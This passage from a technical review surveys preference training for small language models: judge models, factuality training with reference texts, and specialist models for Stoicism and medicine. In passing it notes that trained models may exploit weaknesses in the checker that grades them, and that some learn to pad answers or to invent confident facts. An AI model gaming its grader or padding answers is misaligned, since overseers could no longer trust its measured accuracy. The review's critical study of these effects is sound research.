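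Labelled responses to different queries differ in many ways, so a model cannot easily learn which difference decided the label. To make that difference clearer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second response to each query, intended to receive the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two responses in both orders, and the pipeline kept the pair only if R1's judgement matched the intended labels both times. This produced pairs for between 85% and 99% of the labelled responses.

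Qwen was then trained jointly through SFT to answer the original yes-or-no question and to pick which of two responses meets the criterion. Every training answer included a rationale. Qwen wrote the rationale if it could reach the right verdict, and R1 wrote it if Qwen could not. The scores below are macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

| The response ... | Untrained | SFT on labels | SFT with contrast | GPT 5.6 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
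|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads as human-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| contains nothing criminal | 67.5 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| is harmless and inoffensive | 76.4 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| contains no invented facts | 88.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| fills in a tool's parameters faithfully | 71.6 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| is correct | 78.5 | 94.5 | 97.7 | 85.7 | 90.6 |
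| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 76.1 | 78.6 |

Ordinary SFT on the labels produced 13.4 points of the 15.9-point gain and was enough to beat both closed models on average. The contrasting responses added the other 2.5 points, but the contrast itself may not be the cause, because the pairs also roughly doubled the number of training examples and added newly written responses. A useful control would add the same new responses as ordinary yes-or-no examples. Zangooei and colleagues trained each version only once, so the differences on single criteria are uncertain, though all six are in the same direction.

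Training on the pairs alone barely helped, giving an average of 75.9. A judge that sees one response at a time needs a threshold between safe and unsafe, and a model can learn which of two responses is safer without learning that threshold. Averaging the parameters of a model trained on labels and a model trained on pairs, an established method, gave 86.6, slightly worse than labels alone. Zangooei and colleagues explain that averaging moves every parameter part of the way towards the pairwise model, even those for which the pairs provide no useful signal, while joint training can leave those parameters unchanged.

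The two responses in a pair should differ only in whether they meet the criterion, but those in the published example differ in much more than that. The question is how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response gives two sentences of tips, while the new one refuses, explains why and offers to discuss personal safety instead. Refusals often do meet the criterion, so a judge could learn from such pairs to look for a refusal instead of applying the criterion.

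Zangooei and colleagues did not try DPO, but they suggest using the same pairs for it, with the response that meets the criterion as the chosen answer. Taken literally, their suggestion would train a model to write acceptable responses rather than to judge them. To train a judge, each pair should contain a right and a wrong verdict on the same response, as in Con-J.

### What it means to beat the closed model

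GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash received the written criterion and the response, but no labelled examples, and judged each response once. The small model had been trained on hundreds of examples of how the dataset's makers applied each criterion. On at least two of the six criteria, the closed models seem to have lost points because the labels follow rules that are not in the prompt.

The clearest case is whether a response reads as human-written. The labels are the majority vote of five large language models, not human judgements. Half the responses carry each label, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would have an F1 of 67 for one class and 0 for the other, an average of about 33. GPT 5.6's score of 35.9 suggests that it gave nearly every response the same verdict. Under the prompt, a response fails if it shows characteristics of AI writing, such as a logical structure or a consistent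 vocabulary, and a strict reading of this rule would fail nearly every response.

The prompt for criminal content covers only illegal or criminal material, but the labels come from a dataset that marks responses as safe or unsafe in general. An unsafe but legal response is therefore labelled a fail even though it should pass under the prompt. The trained model can learn this labelling from examples, and it beat GPT 5.6 by 19 points.

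Both closed models won on tool parameters, where the instructions are the most precise. They explain where a value may come from, when a sensible default is acceptable and what the judge should ignore. Because these conventions were written down, the closed models had little to gain from examples. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 71.6 with the same instructions, so following them also takes an ability that the larger models already had and the small one had to learn. The closed models' leads are small, though, at 1.3 and 2.1 points, and come from single runs.

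The correctness score may also be too high because Zangooei and colleagues split that dataset between training and test by answer rather than by question. Each question comes with a right and a wrong answer, so the model may have trained on the right answer to a question and then been tested on the wrong one.

Conventions probably don't explain the whole lead. Without the human-written criterion, the trained model still averages 93.6, against 84.1 for GPT 5.6. Giving the closed models a dozen labelled examples, or correcting the prompt on criminal content, would show how much of the remaining gap is real. The examples might not help much, since they barely improved o3-mini in Croxford and colleagues' clinical study.

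The comparison is good evidence that a small model can enforce a company's own standard, but much weaker evidence that it has better judgement than the closed models, which would have to carry over to cases labelled by someone else. This distinction hardly matters to many buyers. A company that wants its own standard enforced needs a judge that has learned it, and labelling 500 responses may be easier than writing down every rule behind the labels.

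Skill at one judging task often carries over poorly to others. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concludes that fine-tuned judges become classifiers for the task they were trained on, and finds that DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, does about as well when trained as a classifier. In *JudgePanel* (2026), specialised judges did not consistently beat general models, and most of them favoured an answer because of its position. Even among 16 models that had not been trained as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *SLMJury* that the best at deciding whether an answer was right came ninth at rating conversations.

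### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Many of the newer judges use reinforcement learning, which needs the labels but no prepared pairs of judgements. In the most common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of judgements on one case. Each gets a reward R of 1 for the right verdict or 0 for the wrong one, and training raises or lowers its probability according to its advantage:

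A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If six of eight judgements are right, each right one gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case, which is the problem that Con-J's hints address. The main difference from DPO is that the model keeps writing new judgements as it improves, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs.

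Three papers compared the two methods on the same underlying cases. *Think-J* (Huang, He et al., 2025) used human preferences. To make its DPO pairs, it trained a second model to argue for a given verdict, much as Con-J does when given a hint. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) used 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers that an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, had been trained on with DPO. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) started from CompassJudger-7B, which was already a trained judge, and used about 10,000 pairs of answers to reasoning problems.

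The two benchmarks below are RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and JudgeBench, which contains harder problems. To score on a JudgeBench problem, a judge must choose the right answer whichever order the two answers appear in, so random guessing gets 25%.

| Experiment | Benchmark | Start | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | RewardBench | 68.8 | 74.8 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
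| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 77.4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 69.5 | – | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | 32.3 | – | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, CompassJudger-7B | JudgeBench | 49.1 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 56.9 |

On RewardBench, DPO achieved most of what reinforcement learning did. (The SFT figure for Qwen2.5-7B is doubtful, because Huang and colleagues print the same score in every category for a different training method.) On JudgeBench, DPO made both models slightly worse, while reinforcement learning improved them by 8 to 10 points. The gap seems to narrow in larger models. With 70 billion parameters, the DPO judge scored 56.6 on JudgeBench, compared with 60.0 for the one trained by reinforcement learning.

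The last row does not isolate the effect of the training method, because Xu and colleagues used judgements written by Llama-3.1-70B for SFT and DPO, while in reinforcement learning the student wrote its own. They suspect that SFT and DPO did worse because the teacher's text was unfamiliar to the student and the teacher's ability was limited. They also changed GRPO to compare judgements across both orders of the answers, which reduces position bias. Without this change, GRPO reached only 52.0. MaterEval's pairs also consist of teacher text, so it might benefit from pairs of the student's own assessments, but creating them would first require a reference score that is more reliable than the teachers.

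DPO on a student's own judgements can work well when the labels come from outside. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, ran SFT on judgements that GPT-4o had got right. They then took the cases where GPT-4o was wrong or inconsistent, had the student write several judgements of each, and used the dataset's labels to form DPO pairs. Their 7-billion-parameter judge scored 88.2 on RewardBench, against 86.7 for GPT-4o. Their 32-billion-parameter judge scored 87.7 after SFT alone and 92.7 after DPO, though the DPO step also added new, harder cases.

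Small judges score far below closed models that reason at length before answering. The judge that Xu and colleagues trained averaged 50.4 over three sets of reasoning benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o at 47.2 but far behind o3-mini at 70.7 and o1 at 76.6. A majority vote over 30 of its judgements raised its JudgeBench score from 56.9 to 64.9, compared with 76.3 for o3-mini. The training also lowered its accuracy at judging helpfulness and harmlessness from 83.3% to 77.8%.

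The 8-billion-parameter judge of Whitehouse and colleagues was slightly better than GPT-4o at recognising correct answers (59.2% against 57.6%) but worse at predicting which answers people prefer (60.3% against 67.1%). Con-J, by contrast, had its largest lead in predicting people's preferences, after training on 120,000 choices by the same pool of annotators. Whitehouse and colleagues' training pairs contained no human choices.

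## Factual accuracy: pairs scored against reference texts and pairs written from them

A judge model only has to give a verdict, but a model that writes a biography or answers a medical question has to get every claim right. Checking those claims by hand is expensive. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Reference texts such as Wikipedia can replace much of this manual checking, and developers have used them in two ways, to score preference pairs and to write them.

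In a checked pair, a model writes both answers from memory, and software compares their claims with the reference text to decide which answer is better. In a document-written pair, the chosen answer comes from a model that had the documents in its prompt, and the rejected answer comes from a model that did not. MatEval's pairs are document-written, both with and without the rules.

### Ranking answers written from memory

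Tian and colleagues built checked pairs for two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-1 and Llama-2:

1. A model writes ten biographies of each person, or six answers to each medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single claims, such as a year of birth.
3. A small model fine-tuned for fact-checking decides whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim. The share of supported claims is the answer's score. This scoring method, FactScore, comes from earlier work.
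4. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen answer. DPO then trains on the pairs.

Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so 296 people were enough for about 13,000 pairs without any human labels. Llama-1 generated all the answers, so Llama-2 learned from the text of a closely related model.

The version without documents replaces step 3. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1 answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that fall into the largest matching group. If 17 of the 20 agree with each other, the score is 0.85, whether or not those 17 agree with the original claim. This favours answers about things the model is sure of, even though those answers may be false.

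The table shows the average number of true and false claims per answer for Llama-2, followed by the share that were true.

| Llama-2-7B | Biographies: true, false | Share true | Medical: true, false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2, 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8, 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0, 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6, 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1, 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5, 3.5 | 78.3% |
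| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.3, 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4, 4.8 | 70.4% |

The Wikipedia version made fewer false claims and more true ones than the SFT model, so it did not reduce errors just by saying less. The confidence version removed almost as many false claims from the biographies, but it added no true ones and improved the medical answers less. On Llama-1, it slightly raised the number of false medical claims, from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

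Tian and colleagues used FactScore both to select the training pairs and to grade the results, so the trained model might have learned to exploit FactScore's weaknesses. To check this, they hired people to compare Llama-1's answers with Wikipedia. The share of claims these reviewers judged true rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medicine. The biography gain matches FactScore's, but the medical gain of 18 points is smaller than the 27 points measured with FactScore.

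### Training on the right sentences

A checked pair still teaches some of the wrong things. If the chosen answer has eight true claims out of ten and the rejected one has five, DPO makes the two false claims in the chosen answer more likely and the five true claims in the rejected answer less likely. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed these sentences from the loss. The log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its sentences, so the margin becomes

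β × (sum over the true sentences of y_w − sum over the false sentences of y_l).

Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 8,000 questions and tested on 177 questions about other topics. A checker called ANAH-v2 labelled each sentence as true or false, and its labels were used both to build the pairs and to grade the results. The last column shows FactScore's grades for the same models.

| Model | True sentences per answer | False sentences per answer | Share true | Share true, FactScore |
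|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 2.6 | 2.7 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 2.5 | 1.2 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mask-DPO | 3.1 | 0.9 | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 2.9 | 2.6 | 53.4% | 21.9% |

The four models rank in the same order under both checkers, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model scores higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter one. The improvement is 28 points according to the checker used in training, but only 6 according to FactScore.

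On biographies, which were not part of the training, Mask-DPO raised the share of true claims from 30.3% to 39.4%, close to the larger model's 40.5%. But the trained model made only 12 true claims per biography, compared with 17 before training and 24 for the larger model. It became about as accurate as the larger model by making far fewer claims, so a percentage alone is a poor measure of knowledge.

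### Shorter and less useful answers

A score based on the share of true claims favours short answers. An answer with eight true claims out of ten scores 80%, while an answer with two claims, both true, scores 100%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that chosen answers therefore tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and that a model trained on them with DPO learns to write much shorter answers. They did not measure this effect separately, but they used only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than about 10%.

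Matching the lengths did not keep the answers useful. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering factual questions and checked its claims with Google searches. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The table shows averages over six question sets.

| Training | Share true | True claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
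| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on the most accurate samples | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on length-matched pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, with a small reward for more true claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| The same, with a reward for accuracy and usefulness | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model made slightly more true claims after DPO, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers in only 38% of comparisons. Padding may explain this. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model trained with a reward for both accuracy and the number of true claims scored best on both but worst on usefulness, because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. When asked in one early run who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration lawyer and then gave a long series of correct facts about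 immigration law.

The successful solution added 0.1 to the reward whenever a judge model preferred the new answer to the untrained model's, and it kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. No people checked these results, but the judge in training was Llama-3.1-8B, so the model had not trained directly on the preferences of the final grader, GPT-4o.

Training only for helpfulness can make a model produce more false claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, which is far larger than the small models discussed here, to follow instructions better. DPO on pairs ranked by helpfulness raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, while true claims rose only from 21.1 to 24.6. DPO on pairs ranked by accuracy reduced false claims to 23.9, but a GPT-4 judge preferred that model's answers to the helpfulness-trained model's in only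 41% of comparisons.

Their remedy, FLAME, treats factual requests separately. The model first classifies whether an instruction calls for facts. If it does, the SFT stage uses answers sampled from the pretrained model, because answers written by people may contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. The DPO stage then combines helpfulness pairs with accuracy pairs, leaving out accuracy pairs whose two answers differ greatly in helpfulness. The final model was about as helpful as the one trained for helpfulness alone (a win rate of 51%), but it still made more false claims per biography (28.5) than true ones (25.9). For little-known people, it tended to give less detail.

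### When the preferred answer is false

Ordinary preference data can also reward false answers directly, because people often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a plain, correct one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a method called F-DPO, described in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer in a public preference dataset as factual or not. If the chosen answer was false and the rejected one true, the pipeline swapped them. It also added answers into which a language model had inserted plausible errors. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs.

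The loss puts extra weight on pairs with a true chosen answer and a false rejected one:

L = −log σ( β (g − λ) ),

where g is the amount by which the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected answer's. The main experiments set λ to 100 for these pairs and 0 for all others. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO has nearly stopped pushing on a pair once g reaches 30. F-DPO pushes with almost full force until g approaches 100.

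In five of the seven models tested, ordinary DPO on this data made false answers more common. For Qwen2-7B, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini rated below 5 out of 10 for factuality rose from 18.2% to 23.8% with DPO but fell to 8.2% with F-DPO. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 42.4% to 30.2% with DPO and to 8.4% with F-DPO. The extra weight had a larger effect than the swaps. Used alone, the weight lowered Qwen3-8B's share to 15.0%, while swapping lowered it to 28.0%.

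Chaduvula and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all models, but Gemma-2-2B worsened from 9.8% before training to 11.6% after. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. Its grades correlated well with human ones on a sample (r = 0.8), but any factual error in the model would count as correct in both the labels and the grades. On an external test of common misconceptions, run only on the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy also rose with F-DPO, from 50.0% to 58.5%, but fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

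### Answers written with the documents in view

Document-written pairs seem like they should work better than checked pairs, because their chosen answers contain more true claims, some of them new to the model. Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pilot study with Llama-2-7B, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing.

| Llama-2-7B | True claims | False claims | FactScore |
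|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Untrained, with retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT on its own answers | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on answers written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO on checked pairs | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO on document-written pairs | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

Training on pairs written from the reference texts made the model much less accurate. The chosen answers contained 16 false claims on average and the rejected ones 22, but the trained model's answers contained 35. Length alone probably doesn't explain this, because the chosen answers contained slightly fewer claims than the rejected ones. DPO seems to have amplified some other difference between them, perhaps how specific the claims were, beyond anything in the training text.

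Checked pairs helped, but much less than they did for Tian and colleagues. One likely reason is that Tian and colleagues chose well-known people, while the 183 test names in the pilot include obscure ones. A model that has learned few facts about a person has few true claims to select from.

Gu and colleagues found the same harm in Llama-3.1-8B. In one run, the model wrote the chosen answers with the relevant document in its prompt and the rejected answers without it. Training on these pairs lowered the share of true sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%, while training on pairs written entirely from memory raised it to 77.5%. With the document-based pairs, answers grew from about 5 sentences to nearly 13, of which 5.0 were true and 7.6 false on average.

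This result is striking because Mask-DPO ignores false sentences in the chosen answer. Training raised the probability of true sentences only, and the model still learned to make things up. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused this. A more specific explanation is that the test topics did not occur in the training data. Facts about one person would not have helped the model write about another. It would still have learned a style full of confident dates, places and titles, which it could imitate on new topics only by guessing.

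### A small model for traditional Chinese medicine

The same pattern appears, less severely, in a specialist field. In *RACE-Align*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer questions about traditional Chinese medicine, using 4,900 pairs. For each question, an AI search tool collected background material. Gemini 2.5 Flash used this material to write a chain of reasoning and then an answer, which together formed the chosen response. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the student, wrote the rejected response without the material. The researchers first ran SFT on the chosen responses, then standard DPO with the SFT model as the reference.

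Five volunteers with a background in the field rated answers to 100 other questions on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Quality | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Use of the field's ways of thinking | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Logic and depth of reasoning | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Richness of information | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
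| Clarity of the reasoning | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The untrained model was the most accurate of the three, although the abstract lists accuracy among the improvements over it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers and scored the untrained model highest for accuracy, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.0 and 8.0 for the other two. It gave the trained model higher marks for richness and relevance, but these are weaker evidence than the volunteers' ratings because Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the chosen answers.

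The student learned to reason like a practitioner, and it learned this very well for a model of its size. The theories of the field apply to almost every question, so they recur throughout the training data. Facts about a particular herb or complaint recur much less often, which may be why accuracy suffered. (Accuracy here means agreement with the tradition's teaching, not evidence that a treatment works.)

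Here DPO recovered most of the accuracy that SFT had cost, whereas in the pilot study by Lin and colleagues it greatly reduced accuracy. The difference may come from the pairs. In RACE-Align, both responses came from large models, so the rejected one was probably just as detailed and confident as the chosen one, and DPO was less likely to push the student towards more detail. This is a guess, because the two large models also differed in style and in their prompts, and Yan and colleagues tried no other kind of rejected answer. They also used the 100 test questions to choose training settings, which may have inflated the scores of both trained models.

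### Reinforcement learning from augmented generation

Preference pairs written from documents can help a model answer questions about facts it has never seen if the training also covers the documents. *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Nie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called reinforcement learning from augmented generation, which uses multiple-choice questions. For each question, a search system retrieves a few snippets of text. The option to which the model gives the highest probability with the snippets in view is the preferred answer, y_w, and the option to which it gives the highest probability without them is the rejected answer, y_l. After one training step, the updated model chooses again.

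Leaving out limits that stop the last two reward terms from growing too far, the loss is

L = −log σ( r_z + r_w − r_l − γ ), with

- r_z = Σ (β_z / |z|) log π(z), summed over the retrieved snippets z,
- r_w = (β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x, Z), where Z is the set of snippets,
- r_l = (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x).

Here |·| is a length in tokens, β_z and β are weights, and γ is a fixed margin. There is no reference model. If the two choices are the same, β becomes zero and only the snippet term r_z remains.

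The snippet term makes the snippets' text more probable, which is continued pretraining on passages relevant to the question. The second term makes the chosen option more probable when the snippets are in the prompt, and the third makes the unaided choice less probable. The model is tested without the snippets, and no term directly raises the probability of the chosen option in that setting. New knowledge therefore has to enter mainly through the snippet term, and Nie and colleagues say the other two only guide the process.

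They compared the method with SFT on questions and answers, continued pretraining on the documents, and continued pretraining followed by SFT. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B, without documents in the prompt.

| Task (test questions) | Untrained | SFT | Continued pretraining | Both | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam (1,273) | 27.6 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
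| US bar exam (117) | 39.3 | 37.6 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Astronomy (152) | 46.7 | 49.3 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| Events after the training cutoff (162) | 30.2 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 35.8 | 54.9 |

Only the gain on recent events is clearly larger than chance. It is 31 more correct answers than the best alternative, compared with three more on the bar exam and three more on astronomy. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B also improved most on recent events, beating the best alternative by 14 and 10 points.

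The recent-events task also suits the method best. Its document collection has about 51,500 tokens, compared with 17 million for the medical exam and 93 million for the bar exam. Nie and colleagues drew the training and test questions from the same documents, so the snippets used in training often contained the information needed for the test. This was legitimate because the aim was to teach those documents. In the biography experiments, by contrast, the training documents were about people other than those in the test.

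It is unclear how much the preference terms contributed. The ablations remove four parts of the method, but not the snippet term. Training also took 8 processor-hours on this task, compared with about 1 for continued pretraining and SFT together. Some of that time went into choosing options, but the model also saw a snippet again each time a question retrieved it. Continued pretraining with the same number of repetitions would be a fairer comparison, and might produce much of the same gain.

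The model's explanations are evidence that the method does more than store text. GPT-4 Turbo and Grok-3 checked whether the model could explain its correct answers. On the medical exam, the untrained model answered correctly and gave a sound explanation for 26.2% of the questions, as graded by GPT-4 Turbo. This fell to 25.0% after continued pretraining and SFT, although the model got more answers right. With the new method it rose to 32.4%, and Grok-3 also ranked the new method first.

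In another run, Nie and colleagues replaced the chosen option with the official answer. Accuracy on the medical exam fell to 31.0%, and the share of questions with a sound explanation collapsed to 4.2%. They conclude that a model given the answers does not learn the reasoning behind them. But the collapse did not occur on the bar exam or in astronomy, and each ablation was run only once, so unstable training could be the cause.

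### New facts and half-known facts

Pairs scored against reference texts mostly teach a model to choose among facts it has already partly learned, because the texts are used only to rank its answers. None of Gu and colleagues' test topics appeared in training, so their model could not have learned the tested facts there. It must have become better at choosing the claims it was more likely to get right, or at leaving out the rest.

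Gu and colleagues argue that training does more than make good answers more frequent. If that were its only effect, the untrained model should catch up as more answers are sampled and the most accurate one is kept. They sampled up to 256 answers to each question and report that it does not catch up, but the trained model's lead does shrink, from 23 points with one sample to 13 with 256 (94.1% against 81.0%). The best of 16 untrained answers (73.4%) is already more accurate than a single trained one (70.7%). The remaining gap could reflect changed knowledge, as they believe, but it could also come from shorter answers, which are more likely to be free of errors.

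Gu and colleagues also found that training on the half of the topics closest to the test topics, as Llama represents them, gave a score of 73.4%, while training on the most distant half gave 68.9%. Two random halves differed by only about half a point. They suggest that false claims often come from mixing up neighbouring topics, and that correcting one topic helps its neighbours. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that learning new names damages knowledge of similar known ones. Both results suggest that training on one subject can help or harm knowledge of related subjects.

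Pairs written from documents can in principle teach a model new facts, but they make it invent more when the facts in the documents don't apply to later questions. This explains most of the results above. The documents were useless for the test in the two biography and topic experiments, partly useful in Chinese medicine, and directly relevant in the recent-events task. MatEval's rules suit this method because the same thresholds apply to every new alloy.

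Zhao and colleagues show more clearly what a model can store when the facts do apply. They provided about 10,000 characters of training text per fact and kept only test questions that the model could always answer with the fact in its prompt, so failures were due to storage or recall. Facts about real things were no easier to learn than facts about invented ones. Training on questions and answers worked better than training on articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. For tests of reasoning, the best training data were worked examples that used the fact in a chain of reasoning. This supports training on written reasoning as well as verdicts, as both MatEval and RACE-Align do.

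The fine-tuned models are still weak on numbers. They nearly always gave the right order of magnitude, but often not a value close to the correct one, such as 912 instead of 578. Alloy rules need more precision than that. A student model that gave the limit for one crystal structure as 8 instead of 6.87 would misclassify everything in between, and its explanation would still sound like an expert's.

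A small change to the pilot study by Lin and colleagues would test whether pairs written from documents fail because their facts do not carry over to people outside the training data. The training data could include half of the people in the test set, with different questions about them. If accuracy rose for those people and fell for the others, a developer could use the overlap between the documents and future questions to predict whether such pairs would do more good than harm.

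## Three small specialists: Stoic philosophy, statistics and car diagnosis

Three projects used preference training to build specialist models of 3 or 4 billion parameters, for Stoic philosophy, statistics and car repair. In all three, the starting model or the earlier training stages mattered more than the preference step.

### A Stoic trained on 300 passages

In *StoicLLM*, Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions as a Stoic philosopher would. Stoicism is an ancient philosophy that treats virtue as the only true good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote questions to fit passages from the Stoics Seneca and Epictetus. Each passage became the chosen answer to its question, and the Qwen and Llama models, before this training, wrote the rejected answers. The training sets had 100, 200 or 300 pairs.

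Instead of DPO, Khan and colleagues used two methods that have no reference model. Both use p(y), the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so that long and short answers are comparable.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it after finding that SFT on chosen answers also made the rejected ones more likely. Their loss adds a penalty for this:

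L_ORPO = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log [ odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ] ), with odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)).

If the tokens of the chosen answer, an ancient passage, have an average probability of 0.2, and those of the rejected answer, the model's own, average 0.6, the push against the rejected answer is about a fifth as strong as the SFT push towards the chosen one. This assumes λ = 0.1, one of the values that Hong and colleagues used, and it means that ORPO is mostly SFT.

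AlphaPO has no SFT term. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, give each answer a reward and train the model to make the chosen answer's reward higher by at least a margin γ:

r(y) = β (1 − p(y)^(−α)) / α, and L_AlphaPO = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) − γ ).

The parameter α sets the shape of the reward. As α approaches zero, the reward becomes β log p(y), the one used by an earlier method called SimPO, and the loss pushes the chosen answer up as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. At α = 1, with the probabilities from the example above, the upward push is three times as strong as the downward one. A positive α therefore helps prevent likelihood displacement, which DPO allows, where an unfamiliar chosen answer loses probability along with the rejected one. Gupta and colleagues got the best results on a chat benchmark with α slightly above zero.

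Khan and colleagues tested the Stoic models on 100 questions about modern life. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 graded each answer three times, scoring it from 1 to 5 on each of eight criteria, so totals range from 8 to 40.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.79 | 17.65 |
| ORPO with 100, 200, 300 pairs | 28.46, 28.37, 28.98 | 18.66, 21.49, 25.13 |
| AlphaPO with 100, 200, 300 pairs | 28.54, 29.30, 30.92 | 18.55, 19.82, 21.56 |
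| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 32.24 | 26.11 |

The best of the trained Llama models scored lower than Qwen did without training. For both models, putting examples in the prompt also worked better than training, although it makes every call longer.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the mix of text in pretraining limits how far a model can specialise in this way. Qwen started well ahead of Llama, but the results don't show a limit for Llama, which gained 3.6 points between 200 and 300 pairs with ORPO and may not have finished improving. The two models also differ in size and post-training, so the text mix is only one possible reason for Qwen's initial lead.

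It is also unclear how much the extra Stoic passages helped. Every run made three passes over its data in batches of eight, so the model was updated about 113 times with 300 pairs but only about 38 times with 100. Training on 100 pairs for nine passes would separate the effect of more Stoic text from the effect of more training.

ORPO worked better for Llama and AlphaPO for Qwen. Khan and colleagues suggest that AlphaPO's subtler signal needs a strong starting model, while ORPO's penalty keeps a weak one on track. A simpler explanation is that ORPO's SFT term may have helped Llama more because Llama had more to learn from the passages. But according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the trainer they used for AlphaPO can add a similar term, and they don't report whether they turned it on. They also ran each setup only once.

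Most of the trained Qwen models sounded less like the ancient Stoics than the untrained one, even though every chosen answer in the training pairs was a real Stoic passage. Untrained Qwen scored 3.63 for stylistic resemblance, and five of its six trained versions scored between 3.30 and 3.59. Only the version trained with AlphaPO on 300 pairs scored higher, at 3.88.

The rubric has no criterion for factual accuracy. In one published answer, the best Llama model supports its advice with a quotation in the style of a modern self-help book and credits it to Lucretius, a poet of the rival Epicurean school.

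### Do small models lack the idea of social duty?

Every version scored below 2.20 out of 5 on one criterion, duty to humanity as a whole. Examples in the prompt hardly helped, raising Qwen from 1.78 to 1.82 and Llama from 1.40 to 1.59. Khan and colleagues infer that small models lack the concept because their pretraining covered it too little for examples or a few hundred preference pairs to elicit it.

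They tried no larger model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the low scores were due to size. If GPT-5.4 answered the same questions and also scored about 2, the cause would have to be something other than size.

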